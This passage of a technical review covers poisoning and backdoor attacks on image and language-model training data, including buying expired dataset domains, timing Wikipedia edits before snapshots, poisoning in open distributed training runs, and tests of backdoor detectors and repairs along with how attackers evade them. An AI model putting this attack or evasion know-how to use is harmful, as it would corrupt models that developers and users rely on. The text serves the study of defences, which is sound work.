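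The domains received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other visitors not interested in the dataset. The researchers therefore counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including some from each of the six domains. At least half of the address's requests to the domains also had to be for those images. By this test, people downloaded the datasets more than 800 times in six months. The true number is probably higher, since the test misses anyone who spreads a download over several addresses. Many of the counted downloaders also requested the images in the same random order as the published list, which is strong evidence that they were downloading the dataset.

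Few people downloaded the billion-image lists in full. Most used them as a source for smaller collections such as LAION-Aesthetics, which would pass on any poisoned images they included. The logs do not show how many downloads led to a trained model, or whether anyone used those models.

### Poisoning images under fixed captions

A domain buyer controls the images but not the captions, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use the existing captions.

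For each of ten target classes, such as "apple", they found 1,000 captions in LAION-400M that contained the word and whose images were on domains that were available to buy. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced all 1,000 images with one unrelated picture. They also chose ten harmless pictures and put each one under 1,000 captions that the dataset marks as unsafe, to try to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion reject them. The domains for each set of ten attacks cost at most $1,000 in total. They then trained one CLIP model on the dataset with all 20 attacks in it.

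The model assigned six of the ten pictures to the attacker's class, and the filter rejected nine of the ten harmless pictures. Each attack used 0.00025% of the dataset. These success rates are rough because there were only ten pictures per goal, but they show that the attack can work on a dataset more than 100 times as large as the one Carlini and Terzis used.

This experiment used targeted poisoning of single pictures, not a backdoor. To plant a backdoor, the attacker would replace the 1,000 images with many different pictures that all carry the trigger. The resulting image-caption pairs would closely resemble those of Carlini and Terzis, who also found their captions by searching for the class name. Fixed captions are therefore probably only a small obstacle when the target class is common, though the experiment did not test a trigger. The researchers picked classes with at least 1,000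 suitable captions, and an attacker with a rarer target might not find enough.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids automated copying of its live pages and publishes snapshots instead. Many language-model datasets include one of these snapshots. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much larger corpus.

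Moderators often undo vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time will rarely be in a snapshot. But the timing is predictable. At the time of the study, the English snapshot began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers, at about the same speed every time. If t₀ is the published starting time and tᵢ the time at which a program copies article i, then

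tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev),

where "prev" marks the previous snapshot. If the last snapshot reached an article after 5 hours and 20 minutes, the next one will probably reach it after about the same time.

The snapshots do not record when each article was copied, but Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit. The last edit included in the snapshot and the first edit left out give a lower and an upper limit for the copying time. Because the programs copy articles in order, edits to neighbouring articles narrow the range. Carlini and colleagues could predict most copying times to within about half an hour.

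They then studied 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of moderators' reversions came more than an hour after the edit. Combining the two results, they estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would get into a snapshot. This estimate is cautious because they counted an edit as too late if the program might already have copied the article, and assumed moderators had until the latest possible copying time to undo it.

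Souly, Rando and colleagues found in experiments that 250 documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish. At a success rate of 6.5%, getting 250 edited articles into one snapshot would take about 3,850 edits, and Wikipedia would probably block the attacker long before that. An attacker could do better by choosing articles that few people watch, or by repeating an edit after moderators remove it. The reversion times cover only edits that somebody noticed. A rare string deep in a long article might stay there for months, so the attacker wouldn't need to time the edit.

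Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets. Of 35 languages other than English, 22 had a higher estimated success rate than English, mainly because shorter snapshots are easier to predict. The median rate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Multilingual models also tend to depend more on Wikipedia.

### Hashes and slower snapshots

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. If the maintainer of a URL list publishes a hash of each image, the user's download program can hash each file it receives and discard any that don't match. This stops split-view poisoning if the maintainer computed the hashes before the attack, but it doesn't detect images that were already poisoned when the maintainer collected them.

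The main drawback of checking hashes is lost data. Websites often resize or recompress their images, which changes the hash just as an attack would. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions with a copy they downloaded in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million were unchanged. Checking hashes would have discarded 1.8 million of the images still online, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of them, but attackers can design poisoned images that pass the check.

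After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers began to publish hashes of the images in six datasets: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the download program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

Publishing hashes does not ensure that people check them. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes. The script count comes from the paper's 2024 conference version, so it is weak evidence about practice in 2026.

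Reviewers for that conference objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it exposes no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade had lacked such checks. Both points seem right. The weakness is ordinary and has a known remedy, but applying it means losing some data, and maintainers had not done so.

Against frontrunning they proposed two changes. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker could not predict when a program would reach a particular article. If moderators need 2.5 hours on average to find a malicious edit, this would protect about

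1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

of articles from a single edit at a random time. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. In the edit data, moderators had made about 50% of reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would cut the remaining vandalism to a fifth.

The first remedy is weaker if the attacker keeps restoring the edit, and the second makes snapshots a day older. Neither helps when no moderator recognises the edit as malicious. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikimedia changed its procedure.

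General web crawls are harder to protect because they have neither a trusted original nor moderators. One possible defense is to trust an image-caption pair only if it appears on many unrelated websites, which would force an attacker to control many sites.

### Data controls in open training runs

The open language-model runs described earlier use text datasets that curators have already copied from the web, so a poisoned page enters a dataset only if it is online when the crawler visits and then passes the curator's filters. Participants in these runs, who train on their own machines, could also introduce poison.

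| Run | Who chose the corpus | Main sources | Could participants change what they trained on? | What the organisers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect and partners | FineWeb-Edu, code, other web text | Yes, on their own machines | Whether machines were still running |
| Psyche's Consilience | Nous Research | FineWeb, FineWeb-2, code | Yes, if they held their own copy | Whether participants shared results |
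| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | DCLM web text | Yes, on their own machines | Whether updates helped on the assigned text |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pluralis | FineWeb-Edu | No, they held only middle layers | Hardware, connection and software |

In all four runs, the organisers chose public datasets, and participants contributed computing power rather than documents. The answers in the fourth column are inferences from how each system works. None of the checks in the last column would reveal a backdoor.

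*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with machines from 30 contributors. The organisers shuffled and divided the data in advance. Each machine sent a signal every two seconds, and the system removed any machine that sent none for six seconds. This could detect a crash but not a contributor who trained on altered text, whose machine would have kept sending the signal. The system averaged all updates with equal weight. The main protection was that the organisers had approved each participant.

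Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes Psyche, a network in which a program on a blockchain randomly assigns training data to participants. Participants can fetch the text from a server or keep their own copy. Random assignment does not prevent a participant with a local copy from editing the text before training on it.

Nous Research planned to detect such cheating by giving two participants the same work and comparing their results. The comparison has to allow some variation, because machines round numbers differently and each holds a slightly different version of the model. Nous acknowledges that if the comparison allows too much variation, attackers could exert a subtle and consistent influence, and it calls practical verification "still an open problem". Lidin and colleagues, who compared Covenant-72B with Nous's Consilience model, report that the Consilience run admitted only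 approved participants.

Consilience's data plan also repeated its code about five times, from 0.2 to 1 trillion tokens, so the model would have trained on a poisoned code file about five times over the full planned run. For later models, Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* lists another mixture of public datasets, including FineWeb-Edu and DCLM.

For Covenant-72B, the organisers tokenised the corpus in advance and put it in online storage, so everyone started from the same data. A mean of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of those updates were included in the average.

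The scoring system came from an earlier run, described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with no control over who registered. Participants earned tokens with real monetary value according to how much their updates helped, and another part of the system checked that they were not copying one another. These rules are designed to catch people who want payment without doing the work. They are not designed to catch an attacker who trains as required but adds a few poisoned samples.

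**Pluralis-8B** came from the Agora run of May and June 2026. Avraham and colleagues kept the first and last layers on their own machines, so contributors never handled text. An admission service checked each newcomer's hardware and connection and verified that it was running unmodified software. It then issued a short-lived credential, which the organisers could refuse to renew. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that after admission they had no direct way to confirm that a machine was doing the work it was admitted to do.

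Pluralis-8B trained on text selected by the curators of FineWeb-Edu, as did INTELLECT-1 for more than half of its text. A poisoned page in that dataset could therefore reach several models, though not necessarily every model trained on it. Pluralis-8B used 500 billion of the dataset's 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 38%. If the organisers chose that part at random, only about 96 of 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would have entered training. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few. To get 250 into training, an attacker would have needed about 650 in the dataset.

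Another open run, *INTELLECT-2* (2025), let anyone contribute to the reinforcement learning of a 32-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training, so the run adds no evidence about pre-training data.

### Looking for real attacks

These measurements show that attackers could have poisoned real datasets. Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had, by searching for domains that had changed owner since a dataset's release and now served different images.

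They checked every domain in Conceptual Captions with more than ten images. Only one fitted the pattern. A squatter had bought it and returned an advertisement for every image request. This is a confirmed case of a new owner changing what a dataset's users receive, but it was not an attempt to poison a model. A stricter comparison, which flagged any change to a file, found two more domains. Both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registrations lapse and had recompressed their images.

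The search of LAION-400M was less thorough. By August 2022, about 183 million of its 408 million images had changed, on 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains. The researchers inspected a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. But even if they had checked 3,000 domains at random, they could only have concluded with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the rest, or about 4,200 domains, were malicious. A $60 attack would probably use only a few.

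They also had to compare embeddings because they did not have the original files, and a small trigger patch might change an image's embedding too little to count as a modification. The search could not find an attacker who had owned the website all along.

Two publications from late 2026 describe more dangerous outcomes, but they are research, not confirmed attacks. In October, Hu and colleagues published the backdoor that makes agents run an attacker's command. They had planted it in models they trained themselves. In November, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026), which concerns post-training, discussed how poisoned datasets and saved models can make coding agents run malicious code. Researchers have also found, in a public image dataset, trigger-like patterns that apparently arose by accident. Such patterns can affect a model as planted ones do, but they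 are not evidence of an attacker.

This evidence contains no confirmed attacks, which could mean that few people have tried. They may be put off because an attacker has to wait for somebody to train a model on the poisoned data and then get the trigger into that model's input. Attacks could also have gone unnoticed, since a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger.

How much weight a failed search deserves depends on the probability d that it would have found a real attack. If the probability of an attack was p before the search, then afterwards it is

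p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose p is 10%. A search that would catch 90% of attacks lowers p to 1.1% if it finds none, while one that would catch 5% lowers it only to 9.5%. The search of Conceptual Captions is closer to the first case, at least for attackers who bought domains with more than ten images, and the search of LAION-400M is closer to the second. Neither search covers downloads after 2023 or any text dataset. A similar search of web text would be harder, because pages constantly change for ordinary reasons and there is no trusted original to compare them with.

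## Tests of backdoor detectors

A developer can look for a backdoor in the training samples, the finished model, or the inputs the model receives after deployment. Each kind of detector relies on a trace that backdoors usually leave, and an attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid leaving it.

### Outliers among the training samples

If an attacker labels marked planes as birds, the "bird" class contains two groups of images. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that raw pixels vary too much to separate such groups. A trained network separates them better, because the trigger predicts the label so well that training amplifies it in the network's internal features. Their method works as follows:

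1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, record the features R(x_i) of every image in one of the network's late layers, and subtract the class average R̄.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the direction v in which these differences vary most.
4. Give each image the score s_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring images from each class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.
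6. Retrain from scratch.

Tran and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10, using a single pixel or a small X or L shape as the trigger. In 13 of 18 attacks with 250 poisoned images, it missed at most one of them. In the worst case it missed 57, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to a clean network's 1.2%. Clean accuracy stayed at 92% to 93%, even though the method removed 375 images from each of the ten classes, including about 3,500 clean images in total.

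The method assumes that the poison is the main source of variation within its class. If poisoned images make up a share ε of the class and their average features lie at a distance Δ from the clean average, they add

ε(1 − ε) × Δ²

to the variance in that direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, where neither group has a standard deviation above σ in any direction. For ε = 5%, the required distance is 11σ. For ε = 0.01%, it is 245σ. The method may work at shorter distances, but a fixed number of poisoned samples becomes harder to find this way as the class grows.

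An attacker can also make the two groups overlap. Saha and colleagues tested the method on their hidden-trigger attack, in which altered images of dogs still look like dogs, and specified which class they had poisoned. The method flagged 135 images in a class with 100 poisoned ones, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images. In the best case it found almost half of them. The method is still in use; *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of computer code.

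### Lonely images in CLIP's training data

Captioned images have no classes to search one by one, so in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) look for images with unusually distant neighbours. They train CLIP on the suspect data and compare embeddings within random batches of 2,048 pairs. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned pairs on average, so a poisoned image is usually the only one in its batch. Because the trigger has moved its embedding away from those of the clean images, it has no close neighbours.

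Let d(q) be the distance from image q to its 16th nearest neighbour among the images and captions in the batch. The image's score is the average, over its 16 nearest neighbours o, of

d(q) / d(o).

An image in a neighbourhood of even density scores about 1. If d(q) is 0.9 and d(o) is 0.5 for every neighbour, the score is 1.8. A simpler version uses d(q) alone.

Huang and colleagues tested both on 2.3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions. The table gives the percentage of clean pairs that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the poisoned ones. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer type of image encoder than ResNet-50.

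| Trigger | ResNet-50, density ratio | ViT, density ratio | ViT, distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.25 | 22.9 | 6.2 |
| Patch, original captions kept | 11.2 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| Faint overlaid picture | 0.03 | 62.7 | 0.07 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 0.30 | 22.1 | 4.8 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 4.4 | 56.1 | 68.9 |

The detector works much better with ResNet-50, so Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with that encoder and then training any other encoder on what remains. The search takes 15 minutes on four data-centre processors, but the developer must first train a CLIP model, which takes about 100 processor-hours, and then train again on the filtered data.

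Removing the highest-scoring 10% of pairs and retraining cut the patch's success rate from 100% to 0%. The clean-label version, which puts the patch only on images whose captions already name the target, fell from 95% to 0%. Judging by the table, the filter probably left around a hundred of the 1,600 poisoned pairs in the data, so these results fit the idea that an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned samples. With several triggers and targets, the attack still succeeded 15% of the time after filtering.

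Clean accuracy usually changed little. For the patch, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. The largest drop in average accuracy was 3.1 points, for linear classifiers on seven datasets after filtering out an attack with three triggers and one target.

The detector was less accurate on some other datasets, as measured by the probability that a random poisoned pair scores higher than a random clean one. For the clean-label attack, this probability was 97.1% on Conceptual Captions but 89.7% on the larger Conceptual 12M. For the ordinary patch, it was 99.9% on Conceptual Captions and 93.7% on RedCaps, a dataset of captioned Reddit images.

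Huang and colleagues also tried to defeat their detector by adding its score to the training loss, which requires control of training. This made the poison slightly easier to find. They did not test an attacker who controls only the data and designs the poison to evade the detector. The clean-label results suggest that keeping the original captions by itself helps such an attacker.

### A birthday cake as a natural trigger

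Many of the images that scored highest in the unpoisoned dataset were useless, such as placeholders reading "this image is no longer available" paired with the original captions. This helps explain why removing a tenth of the data did so little harm.

Huang and colleagues also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. The pictures make up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the poison rate in the patch experiment. To test whether the cake worked as a trigger, they started from one of the pictures and searched for a pattern that would move any image towards that caption. With their own model, the pattern succeeded on 92.4% of ImageNet test images. With a public model trained on Conceptual 12M, a pattern found the same way succeeded on 98.9%.

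Such a search can also produce an adversarial example, which needs no backdoor. As a check, the researchers ran the search twice for "great white shark", a class without a known trigger, and the patterns succeeded only 45.4% and 13.1% of the time. This is good evidence that the cake is a natural trigger, but the shark searches started from random colours, while the cake search started from a real cake. Starting from a photograph of a shark would have been a better test.

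Natural triggers make detection results harder to interpret. A detector that finds one has found a real weakness in the model, even though no attacker planted it.

### When nearly every alarm is false

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but poisoned samples are much rarer than that. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 0.01% of 400 million image-caption pairs, or 40,000 pairs. A detector that catches 95% of the poison and raises false alarms on 1% of clean pairs will flag:

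- 0.95 × 40,000 = 38,000 poisoned pairs
- 0.01 × 399,960,000 ≈ 4 million clean pairs.

Only 0.94% of the flagged pairs are poisoned. In general, if ρ is the poison rate, c the share of poison caught and a the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

ρc / (ρc + (1 − ρ)a).

Even at the 0.25% false-alarm rate that Huang and colleagues measured for the patch, still only 3.7% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned. The flags are also almost no evidence of whether an attack has taken place, because the detector would flag about 4 million pairs even in a clean dataset.

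Checking the flagged pairs by hand at ten seconds each would take about 11,200 hours. Discarding them all would remove only 1% of the clean data, and the filtering experiment suggests that a developer can often tolerate losing much more. Low precision is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants to identify or accuse an attacker, but a much smaller one for someone who only wants cleaner data.

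Whether discarding the flagged pairs stops the attack depends on what remains. In this example, 2,000 poisoned pairs stay in the dataset. Carlini and Terzis needed only 300 among 3 million for a working backdoor, and although the number needed may rise with dataset size, 2,000 could well be enough. If P is the number of poisoned pairs and m the smallest number that makes the attack work, the defender needs

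P × (1 − c) < m.

If an attacker poisons P = 40,000 pairs and m = 300 are enough to plant the backdoor, the detector has to catch more than 99.25% of the poisoned pairs to prevent it. If the attacker had poisoned only 300 pairs, catching 95% would leave 15, which is probably too few to plant the backdoor. A detector that stops a small attack on a huge dataset can therefore fail against a larger attack.

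Discarding flagged data is also less worthwhile if the false positives are mostly valuable data. A search for isolated images may remove pictures of rare animals or unusual objects along with the poison, and average accuracy on common test sets might not reflect that loss.

### The smallest mark that changes every answer

People who download a finished model usually can't inspect its training data. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for the backdoor in the model itself. The method assumes that a backdoor lets a small mark send every image to the target class, whereas reaching any other class requires changing much more of the image.

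For each class t, the method searches for a colour pattern p and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applying them to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p.

The search minimises

L(f(x′), t) + λ × (sum of m)

over a set of clean images. The first term measures how far the model is from answering t, and the second penalises large masks. The method adjusts λ so that the mark works on more than 99% of the images.

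The defender then compares the mask sizes. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. A class is suspicious if its mask is unusually small and its index is above 2. For example, suppose ten classes have masks of size 15, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110 and 115. The median is 97.5 and the median distance from it is 10, so the first class has an index of 82.5 / 14.8 = 5.6. If its mask had size 75, the index would be only 1.5 and the method would miss it.

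Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models for recognising digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the six matching clean models were all below 2. In a model that recognised 1,283 people, the method flagged 23 other classes along with the target. Checking all 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours when the researchers stopped unpromising searches early.

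The test conditions favoured the detector. In the four models Wang and colleagues poisoned themselves, 10% to 20% of the training samples carried a conspicuous white square covering about 1% of the image. In further tests on traffic signs, the method failed when the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32 image, or when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own triggers. They also had to search every pair of source and target classes to find a trigger that worked on only one source class.

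Neural Cleanse assumes that a trigger is a small mark, so it can miss triggers that blend into the whole image. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a highest anomaly index of 0.81 for a CIFAR-10 model with a faint trigger, lower than the 1.32 of a clean model. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that such methods look for a fixed pattern of pixels and miss triggers such as a change in artistic style. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) describes another invisible trigger that Neural Cleanse missed, though the attacker also changed the network's design.

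In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse reconstructed a nearly perfect trigger for a class that had no poison. For CIFAR-10's "airplane" class, the reconstructed trigger looked like an airplane. In other cases, its search stopped at a poor solution and missed the simple patches it was designed to find.

Encoders are also harder to test because they have no classes to search. The defender can build a classifier on the encoder and test that instead. *BadEncoder* (2021) did this with its own backdoored encoders, and every anomaly index was below 2. The attacker in that paper controlled the encoder's training, so the result is weaker evidence about backdoors from poisoned data alone.

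### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest effort to test model inspection was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that began in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. The programme focused on models from outside suppliers. Users cannot check the training data of these models, so the programme did not cover methods that search training data for poisoned samples.

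*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models when the defender has similar models to compare, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion, the approach used by Neural Cleanse, needs more computation but was arguably the most successful in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

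With both approaches, detectors that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting them took considerable work. The programme also found many natural triggers, which models learn from accidental patterns such as cows standing on grass. Reese and colleagues argue that attackers could exploit these too, so a detector that finds them is useful for safety even when nobody has tampered with the model.

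The report describes the usual detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Even if the trigger is a fixed string of five tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ possibilities. The report recommends combining safeguards, including careful data sourcing, checks on where models come from, and monitoring of their behaviour in use.

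### Testing each input as it arrives

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) looks for backdoor triggers in inputs while the model is in use. A good trigger works on any image, so it should keep working when the rest of the image changes, and the method uses this to detect it.

When an image arrives, the program blends it with each of N clean images and runs the model on every blend. A clean 8 blended with a 5 or a 3 usually confuses the model. An 8 with the trigger gets the attacker's answer each time. If y_ni is the probability that the model gives to class i for blend n, the image's score is the average entropy

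H = −(1/N) Σ_n Σ_i y_ni log₂ y_ni.

A blend for which the model gives two classes a 50% probability each contributes 1 bit, and one that it assigns to a single class with 99.9% probability contributes about 0.01 bits. A low average suggests a trigger. The formula measures the model's uncertainty about each blend but not whether different blends are assigned to the same class, so a model that confidently assigned each blend to a different class would also produce a low average.

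The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, choosing a value of H that only, say, 1% of them fall below. With that threshold and N = 100 blends, STRIP missed none of 2,000 triggered images in the main tests on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. It missed 1.85% when the trigger was a small square on handwritten digits. It also worked against triggers that were 90% transparent and against a large overlaid picture. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs and added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6 milliseconds.

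STRIP is weaker when the trigger works only on some classes, because blending in an image from another class can then disable the trigger. Gao and colleagues planted a trigger that succeeded on 98.2% of images from seven source classes but on fewer than 20% from two others. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed, but a defender without triggered examples would not know where to set the threshold. They conclude that STRIP appears ineffective in this case. *Sleeper Agent* uses such a trigger, designed for one source class.

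False alarms matter more here than in data cleaning. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a service that classifies a million images a day would reject about 10,000 legitimate ones daily, even if no one ever attacked it.

### Removing the backdoor by further training

When a developer finds poison late, fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest way to repair the model without retraining it from scratch, but it is unreliable. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models for one pass, in most cases on a tenth of the original training data. In the four models with white-square triggers, attack success stayed above 93% after fine-tuning on clean data. When they added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of the fine-tuning images and kept the correct labels, attack success fell to 6.7% or less. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points and rose in some models.

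CleanCLIP, which Bansal and colleagues proposed in 2023, repairs CLIP models without knowing the trigger. It fine-tunes the model on clean captioned images, using the usual loss for matching images with captions and a second loss that trains each encoder separately. The second loss trains the image encoder to match altered versions of the same picture, and the text encoder to match altered versions of the same caption. This is meant to make the image encoder rely on what a picture shows, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target captions. CleanCLIP needs a trustworthy set of captioned images, which may be hard to get if the developer distrusts the web.

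Huang and colleagues compared their filter with RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, two methods that resist poison during training. Both methods reduced the patch's success rate to 0.1% or less, but a faint overlaid picture still succeeded more than half the time. Filtering and retraining reduced the overlaid picture's success rate to 0.6%.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DIFT*, combine detection and repair for encoders trained on images alone. Their method interrupts training:

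1. After each pass through the data, it selects the images with the closest neighbours in embedding space.
2. It compares them with ten known clean images from each class and keeps only those far from every class.
3. It repeats this until the selection stops changing, then adds other images with similar embeddings.
4. It fine-tunes the encoder to push the selected images apart, and then resumes training without them.

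Zhu and colleagues look for crowded images, whereas Huang and colleagues look for isolated ones. The two approaches are compatible if poisoned images form a tight cluster far from all other images. At the 1% poison rate that Zhu and colleagues use, a search of the whole dataset finds the rest of the cluster. In a random batch at a 0.01% poison rate, a poisoned image usually has no other poisoned image near it.

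The main tests used CTRL, a faint frequency-based trigger, on three image datasets and three training methods. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 49% to 99% of the time. DIFT reduced the success rate to between 0% and 5.3%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.1 to 4.4 points. Filtering the data with an older clustering method and then retraining left success rates of 37% to 75%. Without DIFT's repair step, the attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time in a test on CIFAR-10.

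This is strong evidence for small image datasets, but a poison rate of 1% is a hundred times the rate in the CLIP attack. Smaller clusters are harder to find by their density. Web images also have no list of classes from which to choose ten clean examples.

A low attack success rate after repair does not prove that the backdoor is gone. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because defenders cannot be sure that nothing remains.

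### Training many models and letting them vote

Certified defences guarantee that a limited amount of poison cannot change an answer, whatever the trigger looks like. In Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the developer divides the training data into k separate parts by a fixed rule, trains one classifier on each part, and uses their most common answer.

Each added sample goes into only one part, so r poisoned samples can affect at most r classifiers. In the worst case, each of those moves its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two votes. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer cannot change as long as

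2r < n₁ − n₂.

For example, if 1,000 classifiers vote 800 to 100, adding 349 samples cannot change the answer. An altered sample may count as two, because the change can move it from one part to another. The guarantee also covers inputs with a trigger. If the gap is large enough, the classifiers would have given the same answer without the poison, though that answer could still be wrong.

The drawback is that each classifier learns from very little data. A guarantee against 300 poisoned pairs requires a gap of more than 600 votes, so at least 601 classifiers. If the dataset has 3 million pairs, each classifier would get fewer than 5,000, far too few to train a useful CLIP model. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would require at least 501 language models, and a corpus of 1.1 trillion tokens would give each about 2.2 billion. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough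 to train a model with only 110 million parameters. Total training compute may not rise much, but every answer requires running all the models.

Dividing the data by source could make the guarantee more useful. If all the images from one web domain go into the same part, an attacker who buys three domains can affect at most three votes, however many images those domains host. The developer would still have to train many weaker models, and the guarantee would fail against an attacker who can buy many domains cheaply.

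### Who can run each defence

The table lists what each defence needs and who has that access in the three decentralized arrangements.

| Defence | Access needed | Web-gathered data, central training | Federated or peer-to-peer | Shared computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | All samples, their labels and the model's features | Developer, if the data have labels | Nobody, for the joint data | Anyone with the corpus and the whole model, if the data have labels |
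| Local density | All image-caption pairs and a model trained on them | Developer | Nobody, for the joint data | Organisers, for the agreed corpus |
| DIFT | All samples, control of training and clean examples of each class | Developer | Nobody, for the joint data | Organisers, if participants cooperate |
| Neural Cleanse | The whole classifier and clean labelled samples | Developer or anyone who downloads the model | Server or participants | Anyone with all the layers |
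| STRIP | Class probabilities and clean samples | Whoever runs the classifier | Whoever runs the classifier | Whoever runs the classifier |
| CleanCLIP | The whole model and clean image-caption pairs | Developer or anyone who downloads the model | Server or participants | Anyone with all the layers |
| Partition and vote | Control of how the data are divided and of separate training runs | Developer | Server, by grouping participants | Organisers |

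Sample detectors suit central training best. With a URL-list dataset, each user has to run the detector on their own download, unless the maintainer has already run it and content hashes show that the images haven't changed since.

In federated learning, each participant could search their own data, but a malicious participant has no reason to do so honestly. The server therefore has to compare updates, as EmInspector does, or test the combined model. Organisers of a shared-computing run can clean the public corpus before training starts, but this will not catch samples that a participant adds later on their own machine.

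Whatever the training arrangement, someone can inspect the finished model or its inputs. But Neural Cleanse and STRIP need a classifier, so they can't check an encoder until someone has built a classifier on top of it. Model inspection is least dependable when a participant controls training, because a malicious trainer can in theory plant backdoors that no practical inspection would find. A contributor who holds one stage of a pipeline can't run any of these defences alone and has to trust whoever assembles the complete model to run them.
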